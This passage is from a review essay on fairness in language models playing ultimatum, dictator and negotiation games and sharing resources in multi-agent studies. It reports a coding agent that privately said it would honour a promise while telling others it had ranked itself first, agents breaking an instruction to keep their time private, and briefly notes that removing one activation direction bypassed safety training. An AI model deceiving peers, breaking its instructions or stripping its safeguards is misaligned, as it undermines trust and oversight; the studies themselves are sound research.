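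A dictator who gives exactly half may be averse to inequality or favour an obvious number. Dodivers and Rafai (2025) separate such motives by multiplying the gift before the recipient gets it. Suppose the dictator has 10 units and every unit given becomes 3. An agent that equalises payoffs gives 2.5, which leaves both players with 7.5. An agent that always gives half gives 5, and one that maximises the total payoff gives all 10.

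Varying the multiplier also allows a finer measure of guilt. If each unit given becomes m units, an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences equalises payoffs when its guilt weight β is above 1/(m + 1), and otherwise gives nothing. This threshold is 1/2 in the ordinary dictator game and 1/4 when gifts triple. A model that gives nothing in the ordinary game but 2.5 units when gifts triple would therefore have a β between 1/4 and 1/2.

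### How much the models refuse

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) measured envy and guilt in Google's Gemma-7B. The model split pools of 2 to 10 units into whole-unit shares, with 100 repetitions of each set-up. As responder, it accepted nearly any positive offer. They estimated an envy weight α of 0.454 and a guilt weight β of 0.542. In the human estimates they used for comparison, envy usually exceeds guilt. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had already found the same pattern of high guilt and low envy across 56 versions of the game.

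Even the low figure for envy is probably too high, because Gemma could not receive an offer smaller than one unit. If a model accepts one unit out of n, its threshold is between 0 and 1/n, so α is between 0 and 1/(n − 2). That upper limit is 1 for a pool of three units and 0.125 for a pool of ten, and it averages 0.34 over pools of three to ten. A pool of two has no upper limit, because one unit is already half. A responder with no envy could therefore appear to have a substantial α. Dividing 1,000 units instead of ten would remove most of this error.

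The estimate of guilt has a different weakness. Corazzini and colleagues derive β from average ultimatum offers, which the risk of refusal can also raise. A dictator game would avoid this problem because the recipient cannot refuse.

Random answers can distort the estimates of both weights. Suppose a responder has α = 1 and faces an offer of 0.2. Its utility from accepting is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so without noise it always refuses. A common noise model sets the probability of accepting to 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where U is the utility from accepting and τ measures how random the choices are. With τ = 0.1, this responder accepts 2% of the time. With τ = 1, it accepts 40% of the time, although its preferences are the same. An analyst who ignored the noise would then estimate a value of α that is much too low.

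*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and noise together. Its inequality weight runs from −1 (inequality-seeking) to 1 (inequality-averse). The weight applies to the absolute gap between the payoffs, so it cannot by itself distinguish envy from guilt. That distinction matters most for whether a norm can last.

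### Generosity that nothing enforces

Agents with guilt but no envy split everything equally among themselves, but they can't stop a payoff-only agent from exploiting them, because they never refuse an offer. A payoff-only agent that joins them and plays each role half the time earns about 0.25 more per game than they do, however many payoff-only agents have already joined. If developers copy whichever agents earn most, the equal splits will disappear.

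Araujo and Uhlig's thresholds show how close a mixed group of models would come to making stingy offers unprofitable. Suppose a selfish proposer faces the six models equally often and treats each model's mean threshold as exact.

| Offer | Models that accept | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 10.0% | 2 of 6 | 30% |
| 11.8% | 3 of 6 | 44% |
| 16.5% | 4 of 6 | 56% |
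| 36.3% | 5 of 6 | 53% |
| 46.7% | 6 of 6 | 53% |

The best offer is 16.5%, but an almost equal split earns the proposer only about two points less. The gap is this small entirely because two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, accept only high offers. If users replaced those two with any of the other four models, an offer of 16.5% would always succeed and earn the proposer 83.5%.

The models gave these thresholds when asked for the smallest share they would accept, and they may behave differently when they receive an actual offer. The thresholds also vary with whom a model represents and whom it plays against. Llama 3.2 3B demanded at least half except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted very little. The consumer products Gu tested also demanded more for clients than for themselves. AI agents that represent people might therefore support fairer offers than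 agents that act for themselves, provided they actually refuse low offers and proposers expect them to.

### Personas, moods and reasoning

A developer can change a model's offers by describing a character for it to play. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 openly available models play characters at five levels of selfishness, from "You rarely act in ways that harm others" to ruthless pursuit of self-interest. Proposers divided €40 either equally or 80–20 in their own favour. The share of equal offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish.

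Responders' decisions changed much less, and not in one direction. They accepted €8 out of €40 in 69% of cases at the least selfish level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the most selfish. Five of the models always accepted, at every level. The word "fairness" became much rarer in the models' justifications as selfishness rose, so a researcher who read only the justifications would have expected a much larger change in behaviour.

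In the human data that Ferraz and colleagues use, more selfish people accepted the low offer less often, but the paper's introduction describes the opposite pattern. The weak effect on the models' acceptance is therefore better established than the claim that it differs from the effect in people.

Among the models, the persona accounted for 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% of the variation in acceptance, while the choice of model accounted for 42% of the variation in acceptance. Sampling temperature made almost no difference to either. When the researchers rewrote the personas to state what each meant for payoffs, responders reacted more strongly, but their acceptance rates moved further from human ones. A smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 800 decisions, produced even more all-or-nothing behaviour.

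Other changes to the prompt have smaller or less consistent effects. Gemma-7B's average offers stayed between 46% and 48% whether Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names. Polachek and colleagues added a second instruction to respond as a human would, and offers rose in seven of the ten models. Many of those models already offered more than people did, so the instruction often made them less like people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models in the dictator game, with $5 to $15 to divide and several equivalent wordings. Inducing sadness increased giving in models that reason before they answer, as it does in people, but had weaker and less consistent effects in other models.

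Giving a model a persona may also only partly change how it bargains. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, to be greedy, fair or selfless. The models nearly always chose a strategy that matched the instruction, but the greedy and selfless ones reached less extreme splits than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences moderates the extremes. But their pairs could bargain for up to five rounds, so a greedy first offer could be rejected and followed by a more moderate deal, which could not happen in a one-shot game.

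The same experiment tested the effect of having a model reason about what the other player believes and wants. In a first analysis, this reasoning brought behaviour closer to the human norms the researchers used. When they accounted for decisions within a simulation not being independent, most of the effect of reasoning method disappeared, while the effect of the assigned persona largely remained.

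A model that makes generous offers may stop making them when someone rewrites its system prompt. Researchers should therefore measure offers separately with no persona, with the prompt the developer will actually use, and with an instruction to maximise the client's payoff.

### When the model has already seen the game

A language model may reproduce what it has learned about the ultimatum game instead of responding to the payoffs it is given, which researchers call contamination. In an example from Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reasons that it could offer 1 rupee out of 20, then cites the 30% to 40% that proposers offer in many experiments, and considers offering 5 to 8 rupees. Because the human results are now part of the model's reasoning, they can't serve as an independent comparison.

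Araujo and Uhlig judge from the models' explanations that copying experimental results played little or no role in their study. These explanations are weak evidence, because a model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning its source. Asking whether the model recognises the game doesn't help much either, since Bin Tareaf asked this separately and found that the answers did not predict behaviour.

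*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models with people. In bargaining games, models tended to make more equal offers and refuse fewer unfair ones than people did. Teo could not calculate an average gap because the studies measured different things and their abstracts rarely reported its size. Teo attributes the gap to models retrieving the solutions in game theory textbooks, while people depart from those solutions because their ability to calculate is limited.

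But models that split more equally than people are further from the textbook solutions. Retrieval could still explain the results if some models reproduce the theory and others the experiments, since the same textbooks cover both. In that case, the size of an offer would not show whether the model had retrieved it.

Teo proposes rewording familiar games to see whether the answers stay the same. Changing the payoffs as well is a stronger test, because the remembered answer is no longer the most profitable. Bin Tareaf did this by giving responders 40 points out of 100 whenever they refused an offer. A responder that cares only about its own payoff should now refuse any offer below 40, instead of accepting every positive offer.

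The test needs offers between about 30 and 40, where accepting earns more but people typically refuse. In Bin Tareaf's original design, each model played both proposer and responder, and seven of the nine models never faced such an offer because their proposers never made one. He therefore gave all twelve responders the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, and repeated each offer twenty times.

Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, moved its threshold to 40. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Four other models moved their thresholds by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even 10 points when refusing would have brought 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game. Average rejection rates in that game could make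 Qwen3-8B look payoff-driven and the other two look strongly committed to fairness, although none of the three was adjusting its answer to the offer.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because people often refuse offers below about a third. The boundary could also be explained by Fehr and Schmidt's model if the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. A responder that refuses then finishes 40 points ahead, and guilt about being ahead makes refusing less attractive. With no envy and a guilt weight of 0.2, refusing is worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, so the responder should refuse 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. The same responder should accept every offer in the ordinary game.

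Varying the payment for refusing would distinguish the two explanations. If Qwen3-32B has that guilt weight and an envy weight of zero, its threshold should be 8 when refusing pays 10, 16 when it pays 20 and 24 when it pays 30. If it has memorised the human boundary, the threshold should stay near 30 in all three cases.

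## Finding out whether training put the fairness there

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that language models may make human-like offers because human text dominates their training data. Gu credits alignment training instead. Fairness from either source would be inherited. If it came from text, a model should show it before any post-training, and models from different developers should share it to the extent that they learned from similar text. If it came from post-training, it could differ between developers and disappear when one of them changes its methods. Offers from a finished model fit both explanations, so researchers have to compare models whose training differs.

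| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model before and after post-training | Whether equal offers exist before post-training | Which part of post-training changed them |
| Successive models from one developer | Whether the behaviour lasts from one release to the next | Which of many changes altered it |
| A model before and after training on its own payoff | Whether the behaviour survives an incentive to drop it | Where it came from |
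| A model with its internal representation of fairness turned up or down | Whether that representation affects its choices | When the model acquired it |

### Testing a model before post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a document instead of answering a question. Researchers can't simply ask it for an offer, but they can give it an unfinished sentence, such as "Anna received 100 tokens and offered Ben", and read the probability that each number from 0 to 100 comes next.

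A base model completes documents, while a post-trained model usually plays in a chat, so comparing them directly changes both the training and the format. Suppose a base model offers 40% on average when it completes documents, and its post-trained version offers 50% in a chat. If the post-trained model also offers about 40% when it completes the same documents, post-training has changed how it acts as an assistant but has barely changed its predictions about what people offer. Researchers therefore need to test both models in both formats, giving the base model a few sample chats to imitate.

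The unfinished documents look like reports of experiments, which makes a base model more likely to repeat the published human results. Changing the payoffs, for example with Bin Tareaf's payment for refusing, is therefore at least as necessary here as in a chat. Researchers should also record refusals, because post-training could change offers and refusals in opposite directions. A model that has learned to be agreeable might offer more and refuse less, which would produce the high guilt and low envy that Corazzini and colleagues measured in Gemma-7B.

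The closest evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites work by Cheung and colleagues in which training on human feedback amplified models' biases relative to base models. One of these was omission bias, a preference for causing harm by inaction rather than by action, which reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. Post-training can evidently change a model's social judgements a great deal, and not always towards human ones. But those dilemmas don't involve dividing anything, so we can infer little from them about offers.

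### A claim about pretraining, traced to its source

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* makes the most direct claim about the origin of bargaining fairness. It states that fairness emerges from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, citing Bhattacharya, Svedas and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models*. But the sentence contrasts pretraining with "an explicit guarantee" of fairness, not with post-training, so it may mean only that nobody programmed fairness in as a rule. That would also be true if the fairness came from post-training.

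Bhattacharya and colleagues built interactive environments around the one-shot ultimatum game and open-ended Nash bargaining. These games measure how a model negotiates, but attributing the result to pretraining would also require having a base model, or a copy saved before post-training, play the same games. *Conditional Graph Diffusion* cites the same six-page paper for a different finding, that language models still struggle with commitment and legitimacy in high-stakes settings. The pretraining claim is a plausible hypothesis, but one sentence in another paper's literature review can't establish it.

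Researchers also disagree about which stage of training makes models give in too easily in price negotiations. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, blame pretraining objectives that reward "fluency and agreeableness". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, blame the excessive politeness of instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow instructions. The second explanation seems more likely, because pretraining teaches models to predict text, which rewards agreeable replies only where the text is agreeable. Testing a base model in the same negotiations would settle the question.

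### What changes between developers and releases

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including the ultimatum and Nash demand games. Each model received the rules and the full history of play, but no system prompt. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total in the ultimatum game and claimed 32% to 41% in the demand game. OpenAI's newest models offered less and claimed more, though the paper gives no figures for them.

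Affonso compares these offers with the 40% that people offer on average. The comparison is loose, because people usually play once, while the models played every game for at least five rounds. Anthropic's models don't seem to follow a single rule of equal division. A model following that rule would claim 50% in the demand game. Two models that each claim 32% leave 36% of the total unclaimed, and two that each claim 41% leave 18%.

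The largest differences were in cooperation, which Affonso measured in ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table lists some of the results by model size, from the earliest release to the latest.

| Models | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
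| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2%, 35.7% |

The paper's summary reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. The OpenAI figures exaggerate the fall because they compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, but cooperation also fell sharply within each size. Among OpenAI's larger models, however, GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the upward trend at Google.

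Going by the published rates, a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection nearly double, from 49.7% to 93.7%. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times more often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

These results show that a developer's next model may behave very differently from its last, but they don't explain why, because the developer can change the training text, the model's size and every stage of post-training at once between releases. Growing ability doesn't sufficiently explain the differences either. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which tested leading models in three multi-round bargaining games, challenges the assumption that better general reasoning makes models' strategies converge.

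All 25 models received the same kind of prompt, so differences between them probably come from how their developers built and trained them. The models were much more alike in coordination and strategic reasoning than in cooperation, so Affonso attributes the shared skills to pretraining and the differences in cooperation to post-training. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate more because of constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. But developers also choose different pretraining text, which could explain the differences in cooperation, and similar post-training could explain the shared skills. Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. A proper test would be to post-train two copies of one base model, using the written principles for only one.

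The developer's identity also predicts cooperation less well than the paper implies by calling it "the dominant predictor". If each model counts once, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation in the 25 published rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

Some of the remaining variation comes from which opponents the models played. Nine larger models faced only fixed, programmed strategies, while the other 16 also faced one another. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, cooperated 71.5% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds and Haiku's in only 50%, and both models mostly returned cooperation and punished defection. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and reacted to it as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%,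 closing nearly half the gap. Opus's own play explains some of its opponents' higher cooperation, since several of the programmed strategies reward cooperation, but a comparison of training should give every model the same set of opponents.

### Cooperation is not fair division

In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The pair's total is 2 if neither cooperates, 5 if one does, and 6 if both do, so a model that maximizes only the total would always cooperate. Given ten units to divide, the same model would have no reason to choose 5 and 5 over 9 and 1, because both add up to ten.

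Cooperation and fair bargaining don't always go together in the data either. When models played one another, their average claims in bargaining stayed between 32% and 51% of the total, whatever their rate of cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games, yet its mean ultimatum offer in Araujo and Uhlig's tests was 44%. GPT-5 Mini was low on both measures, cooperating 6% of the time and offering 7.5%. A fall in cooperation between releases is therefore a reason to measure offers and refusals again, but it can't replace those measurements.

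Cooperation, like generous offers, can have more than one motive. The last round helps tell these motives apart, roughly as the dictator game does for offers, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth and last, while Claude Opus 4.6's went from 56% to 57%. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Telling the model just before the last round that its partner can't respond would help separate these explanations.

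### Rewarding a model for its own payoff

The third comparison takes a trained negotiator and rewards it only for its own gains. If it stops splitting evenly, its earlier fairness depended on the absence of such an incentive. Researchers need to know how the two sides divided the surplus, not just the share of deals closed and the agent's average profit.

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues introduced *Deal or No Deal*, a task in which two agents negotiate in ordinary language over a set of items. Their systems were recurrent neural networks, far simpler than current language models. One version learned by imitating human dialogues, and another had further training for reward. *Conditional Graph Diffusion* reports, without giving amounts, that the imitators reached roughly symmetric divisions and that the reward training destroyed this symmetry. The origin of the symmetry is clearer than it would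 be in a modern language model, because these networks had learned to negotiate from people.

The same account cites a later study by Chawla and colleagues (2023), which found that selfish reward training does not necessarily make outcomes less fair, and that organising the training differently can restore near-symmetric outcomes. Reward training can therefore remove an inherited habit of fair division, but does not always do so.

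Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from another copy of the same model. The buyer had a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. When they agreed on a price P that both could afford, the buyer's reward was

(B − P)/(B − C)

which is the buyer's share of the surplus. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. Failed negotiations earned 0, and offers above the budget earned −1. A reward of this kind is called verifiable because a program can calculate it without anyone judging the conversation.

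The paper's "untrained base model" has "Instruct" in its full name and had already been trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore compares a post-trained model before and after further training, so it can't show what pretraining contributed.

Liu and colleagues did measure how the surplus was divided, and the table gives the buyer's reported share on completed deals. The first four sellers were language models with different instructions, and the last was GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had never bargained with.

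| Seller | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 84% | 44% |
| Begging | 15% | 70% | 42% |
| Insulting | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Unyielding | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 41% | 18% |

The buyer had no habit of equal division for training to remove. It gave the ordinary seller about three-quarters of the surplus before training and kept more than four-fifths afterwards. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the same training raised the buyer's share from 4% to a reported 41%, closer to half. The 41% is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure for the average reward, which counts the quarter of negotiations that failed as zero. If 0.41 is the average reward, the buyer's share of completed deals was about 54%, which is also much closer to half than 4% is.

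Against the insulting seller, the trained buyer got almost exactly half, although nothing in its reward favoured half and the seller's instructions were to intimidate. A researcher who tested only this seller would have found an equal split that neither side was seeking. *TERMS Bench*, a negotiation benchmark, warns that results against another language model mix the agent's competence with its counterpart's behaviour, and the table illustrates this.

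Liu and colleagues attribute general-purpose models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". If they are right, empathy had little effect on GPT-5.4, whose share was only two points lower than against the ordinary seller. The trained buyer, which had learned to pursue its own payoff, had a share 14 points lower.

Refusals restrained the buyer for only part of its training. At first it learned to open with very low offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, the seller kept walking away, so fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and more deals went through. After round 30, it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The seller was not learning, so it could not adapt. If both had been learning, each might have kept the other to a more even division, as the Q-learners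 that started from random values did.

Neither side knew the other's limit, so even a buyer that wanted an equal split could not have calculated one. A buyer with a budget of $50 would need to know that the seller's cost was $30 to recognise that a price of $40 splits the surplus equally. Researchers could tell the trained buyer both limits and see whether it accepts $40 or still holds out for less. This would show more about its attitude to fairness than how well it haggles without knowing the seller's cost.

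Bergemann and colleagues also measured each side's share of the surplus. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. First, the models imitated negotiations that language models had generated by playing one another, which roughly doubled the trained models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but eroded the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

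Even a reward based only on an agent's own payoff can make the agent less demanding. Suppose a buyer that holds out for 60% of the surplus closes half its deals, while one that settles for 40% closes nine in ten. If failed negotiations count as zero, the first earns an average of 30% of the surplus and the second 36%. Reward training would then move the buyer's share from 60% to 40%, past an equal split, even though the reward doesn't favor equality.

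The percentage change in an agent's share doesn't show whether the division became fairer. Doubling a 20% share brings it closer to half, but doubling a 40% share takes it to 80%. Bergemann and colleagues' prompts also already recommended hard bargaining, including aggressive opening offers, so training that starts from them can't show what would happen to a model that splits evenly by default.

A better test of inherited fairness would start the same training from two versions of one model, one that normally offers half and one trained to offer a tenth. Proposers and responders would both keep learning, and responders could refuse offers. If both versions ended at the same division, the training game would have determined the result. If they still made different offers after long training, some of the original habit would have survived.

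### Steering fairness inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it plays, without changing its training or prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. The other uses a probe, which learns from labelled examples which direction in that activity corresponds to a trait. With either method, researchers can strengthen or weaken the pattern they find and observe the model's choices.

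Across four tasks, including the ultimatum game, both methods often changed behaviour more effectively than telling the model to adopt a persona. Their advantage was smaller over prompts that included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Ferraz and colleagues found that persona prompts can change what models write about fairness much more than whether they accept an offer, so the models' choices are the better measure of whether steering works.

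Fan and colleagues used the ultimatum game to measure altruism, with the model responding to offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. The responder role is badly suited to this because a selfish responder accepts 10 tokens, and so does an altruistic one, since the proposer then keeps 90. If steering makes the model accept more offers, the change could reflect either altruism or self-interest. A steering study of fairness needs to record both refusals of low offers and gifts in the dictator game.

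To find out whether a model's ordinary offers depend on its representation of fairness, researchers have to weaken that representation. Strengthening it shows only that it can change the model's choices. If a model normally offers half and still does so with the representation switched off, something else produces the offer, perhaps a preference for round numbers. For comparison, researchers should also disturb the model by the same amount in random directions, since any large disturbance might make its answers erratic. Such a test is feasible because, in safety research that Fan and colleagues cite, removing a single direction from a model's activity reliably bypassed its safety training.

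Steering the base model can also help show whether the fairness predates post-training. Researchers would find the direction in the post-trained model, apply it to the base model, and see whether offers in the unfinished documents move in the same way. If they do, the representation existed before post-training, and post-training at most changed how strongly it influences the model's offers.

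## Observing groups of AI agents that share a resource

An agent that offers half to a stranger may behave differently among agents it deals with every day, some of which owe it favours. Researchers have begun to place several language-model agents in one environment and record the rules they settle on. *SCARCE* comes closest to testing how such agents divide a resource. In the other group studies, agents conserve a shared stock, make donations or agree on a name, so those studies test cooperation or coordination rather than division.

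### Five coding agents and one machine

The five agents in *SCARCE* rebuild each program from its compiled version and its documentation. They may not decompile it, so they have to run it to learn what it does, and only one agent can use the shared machine at a time. In the standard set-up, each agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and a run lasts up to four tasks. The agents divide the machine as follows:

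1. Each agent that wants the machine states which place in the queue it wants, for how long (at most five minutes) and how many credits it bids.
2. It explains its request to the others and can then exchange private messages with them.
3. Each agent ranks all the candidates, and a scheduler turns the rankings into a queue.
4. Every agent in the queue pays its own bid when its turn begins.

The deadline clock stops during negotiation but runs while an agent waits in the queue. Agents are instructed to rank the others mainly by bid, highest first, but are given no rule for ties. Because every agent votes on every other agent's place, an agent can benefit from the others' goodwill even in an auction.

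The researchers call an arrangement an institution if the agents devised it themselves and it lasted beyond the round in which they made it. Three language models classified what the agents wrote. The table gives the percentage of rounds in the first task that contained each behaviour.

| Behaviour | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
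| Trading favours (reciprocity) | 18 | 21 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forming a coalition | 27 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 6 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favouring a coalition partner over similar rivals | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Making or citing a rule | 5 | 5 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving way to a needier agent | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
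| Putting the shortest job first | 26 | 50 | 44 | 32 | 41 | 29 | 14 | 15 |

Almost all the favours and coalitions appeared in the four newer, larger models. The other models relied on ordinary scheduling rules such as shortest job first. Letting GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer made its scheduling arguments more varied, but it still formed no coalitions and traded no favours.

### Tie-breaks, favours and concessions

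Some of the tie-breaks were arbitrary. In one run, an agent proposed ranking equal claims by task number, a convention like driving on the right, because every agent could apply it without discussion. Another agent later cited the rule as established.

Other rules had a purpose, and agents sometimes defended them when they no longer served it. In one Kimi K3 run, the agents settled ties between equal bids by putting the shorter request first, then the nearer deadline. Late in the run, the two criteria conflicted. One agent wanted 120 seconds and had about 225 left before its deadline, while another wanted 150 and had about 152 left. If the first agent went first, it could use 120 seconds and the second could use 32, but in the reverse order the second could use 150 and the first 75. The second agent asked for an exception. The first replied that it had lost an earlier tie to the same agent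 under the same rule, and that a convention "that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention". Two agents that had run out of time, and so had nothing to gain, sided with the rule, although it would waste 73 seconds of machine time.

Favours worked in a similar way. In a GLM-5.3 run, two agents had each bid 350 credits for four minutes. One had given way in an earlier tie because the other promised to do so next time. The agent that owed the favour wrote in its private reasoning that it was honouring the promise in full, but in its messages that round it argued for going first and told a third agent that it had ranked itself first. Counts based on what agents write therefore need checking against their final rankings.

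In a GLM-5.2 run, one agent gave way to a needier one. The highest bidder, at 300 credits, had time to wait. A rival that had bid 250 needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 left, so almost any delay would cut into its work. The highest bidder ranked this rival first. The researchers attribute such concessions to inequity aversion, but an agent that wanted the group to get as much work done as possible might have done the same. Researchers could separate the two motives by creating cases in which the stronger agent would lose more machine time by giving way than the needier one would gain.

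This concession also depended on agents breaking an instruction to keep their remaining time private. They regularly announced it to plead for a better place, and the others had no way to check these claims. An agent could therefore exploit its neighbours' consideration by inventing emergencies, but the study did not include one that tried.

### How much came from the design

When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's memory of earlier rounds, reciprocity fell from 18% of rounds to 0 and coalition formation from 27% to 0. They conclude that relational behaviour needs memory. But part of this result was inevitable, because the researchers had instructed agents without a history not to claim or imply that anyone had said anything before, so these agents could hardly return a favour. The lack of new coalitions is slightly stronger evidence, since an agent can make a promise about the future without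 remembering the past, but the agents were also instructed to reason from the current round alone.

The design made institutions easier to maintain for agents with memory. A language model summarized the older rounds, with instructions to keep conditional promises nearly word for word, along with any agreed rule for settling ties. The agents might have formed far fewer institutions if the summaries had kept only bids and results.

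The relationships weakened as runs went on, and agents began to outbid one another. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. But it also rose from 750 to 1,000, the whole budget, for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had formed no such relationships. Rising bids alone are therefore poor evidence that a norm has collapsed.

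The researchers acknowledge that the reports agents received after each task may have sped up the decline. The reports counted finishing the task as the only success and included an instruction to drop any strategy that had not achieved it. No model finished a task in the first part of the run, so every strategy, including keeping promises, had failed by this standard. In a later round, one GLM-5.2 agent told another that both their reports gave "rotation deals and late positions" as the reason for missed deadlines. A fairer test of stability would report how much machine time each strategy gained or lost.

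### Did the machine time end up evenly shared?

The researchers say they have not established whether the institutions improved or worsened collective outcomes. The most successful of the five agents won first place in 25% of rounds for GLM-5.3, 28% for Kimi K3 and 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If all five agents had equal chances in every round, the most successful one would win about 23% of GLM-5.3's 237 rounds and 26% of Luna's 83 by luck alone. First place was therefore spread about as evenly in Luna's groups, which had no favours or coalitions, as in GLM-5.3's. Equal budgets can explain this without any norm of fairness.

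Unequal budgets give a better test. When one agent started with 500 more credits than the others, it won 34% of the rounds it entered in GLM-5.3's groups and 73% in Luna's. In GLM-5.3's groups, the richer agent spent heavily early on and won only 11% of rounds once its budget was nearly gone, so the more even result doesn't show that the other agents restrained it. Counting first places also gives little information about how many minutes each agent received or how it used them.

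Some arrangements worked against outsiders. In 6% of GLM-5.2's rounds, agents favoured a coalition partner over rivals with similar requests. The researchers compare standing agreements to take turns with bid rotation, a form of collusion in which bidders agree in advance who will win each auction. Taking turns can be fair to the two agents that agree to it but unfair to the other three. The researchers leave open whether agents punish those who break their promises. Without punishment, an arrangement is closer to a convention or a private deal than to a fairness norm.

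Nobody told the agents to return favours or help those short of time, but they may well have learned to do so from training text in which people queue, cite precedent and repay kindness. Agents running on some models did favours in the queue, while those on other models did none, so sharing a machine may only have given agents an occasion to show behaviour they had already learned. A natural control would be a group of agents that start with random behaviour and learn only from payoffs in a simplified version of the same queue.

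### Fishing without knowing the payoffs

In a common-pool game, everyone can take from a shared stock that regrows, and the stock collapses if they take too much. Most such tests tell agents exactly how their actions produce rewards, so a model may recognise the game and recall a cooperative answer. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025). Their agents chose how hard to fish, then saw their own results and those of a few peers. They could give up some of their own reward to punish another agent, and each round they proposed and voted on a rule for the group. The preprint and the version presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026 describe the same study, so they are not independent evidence.

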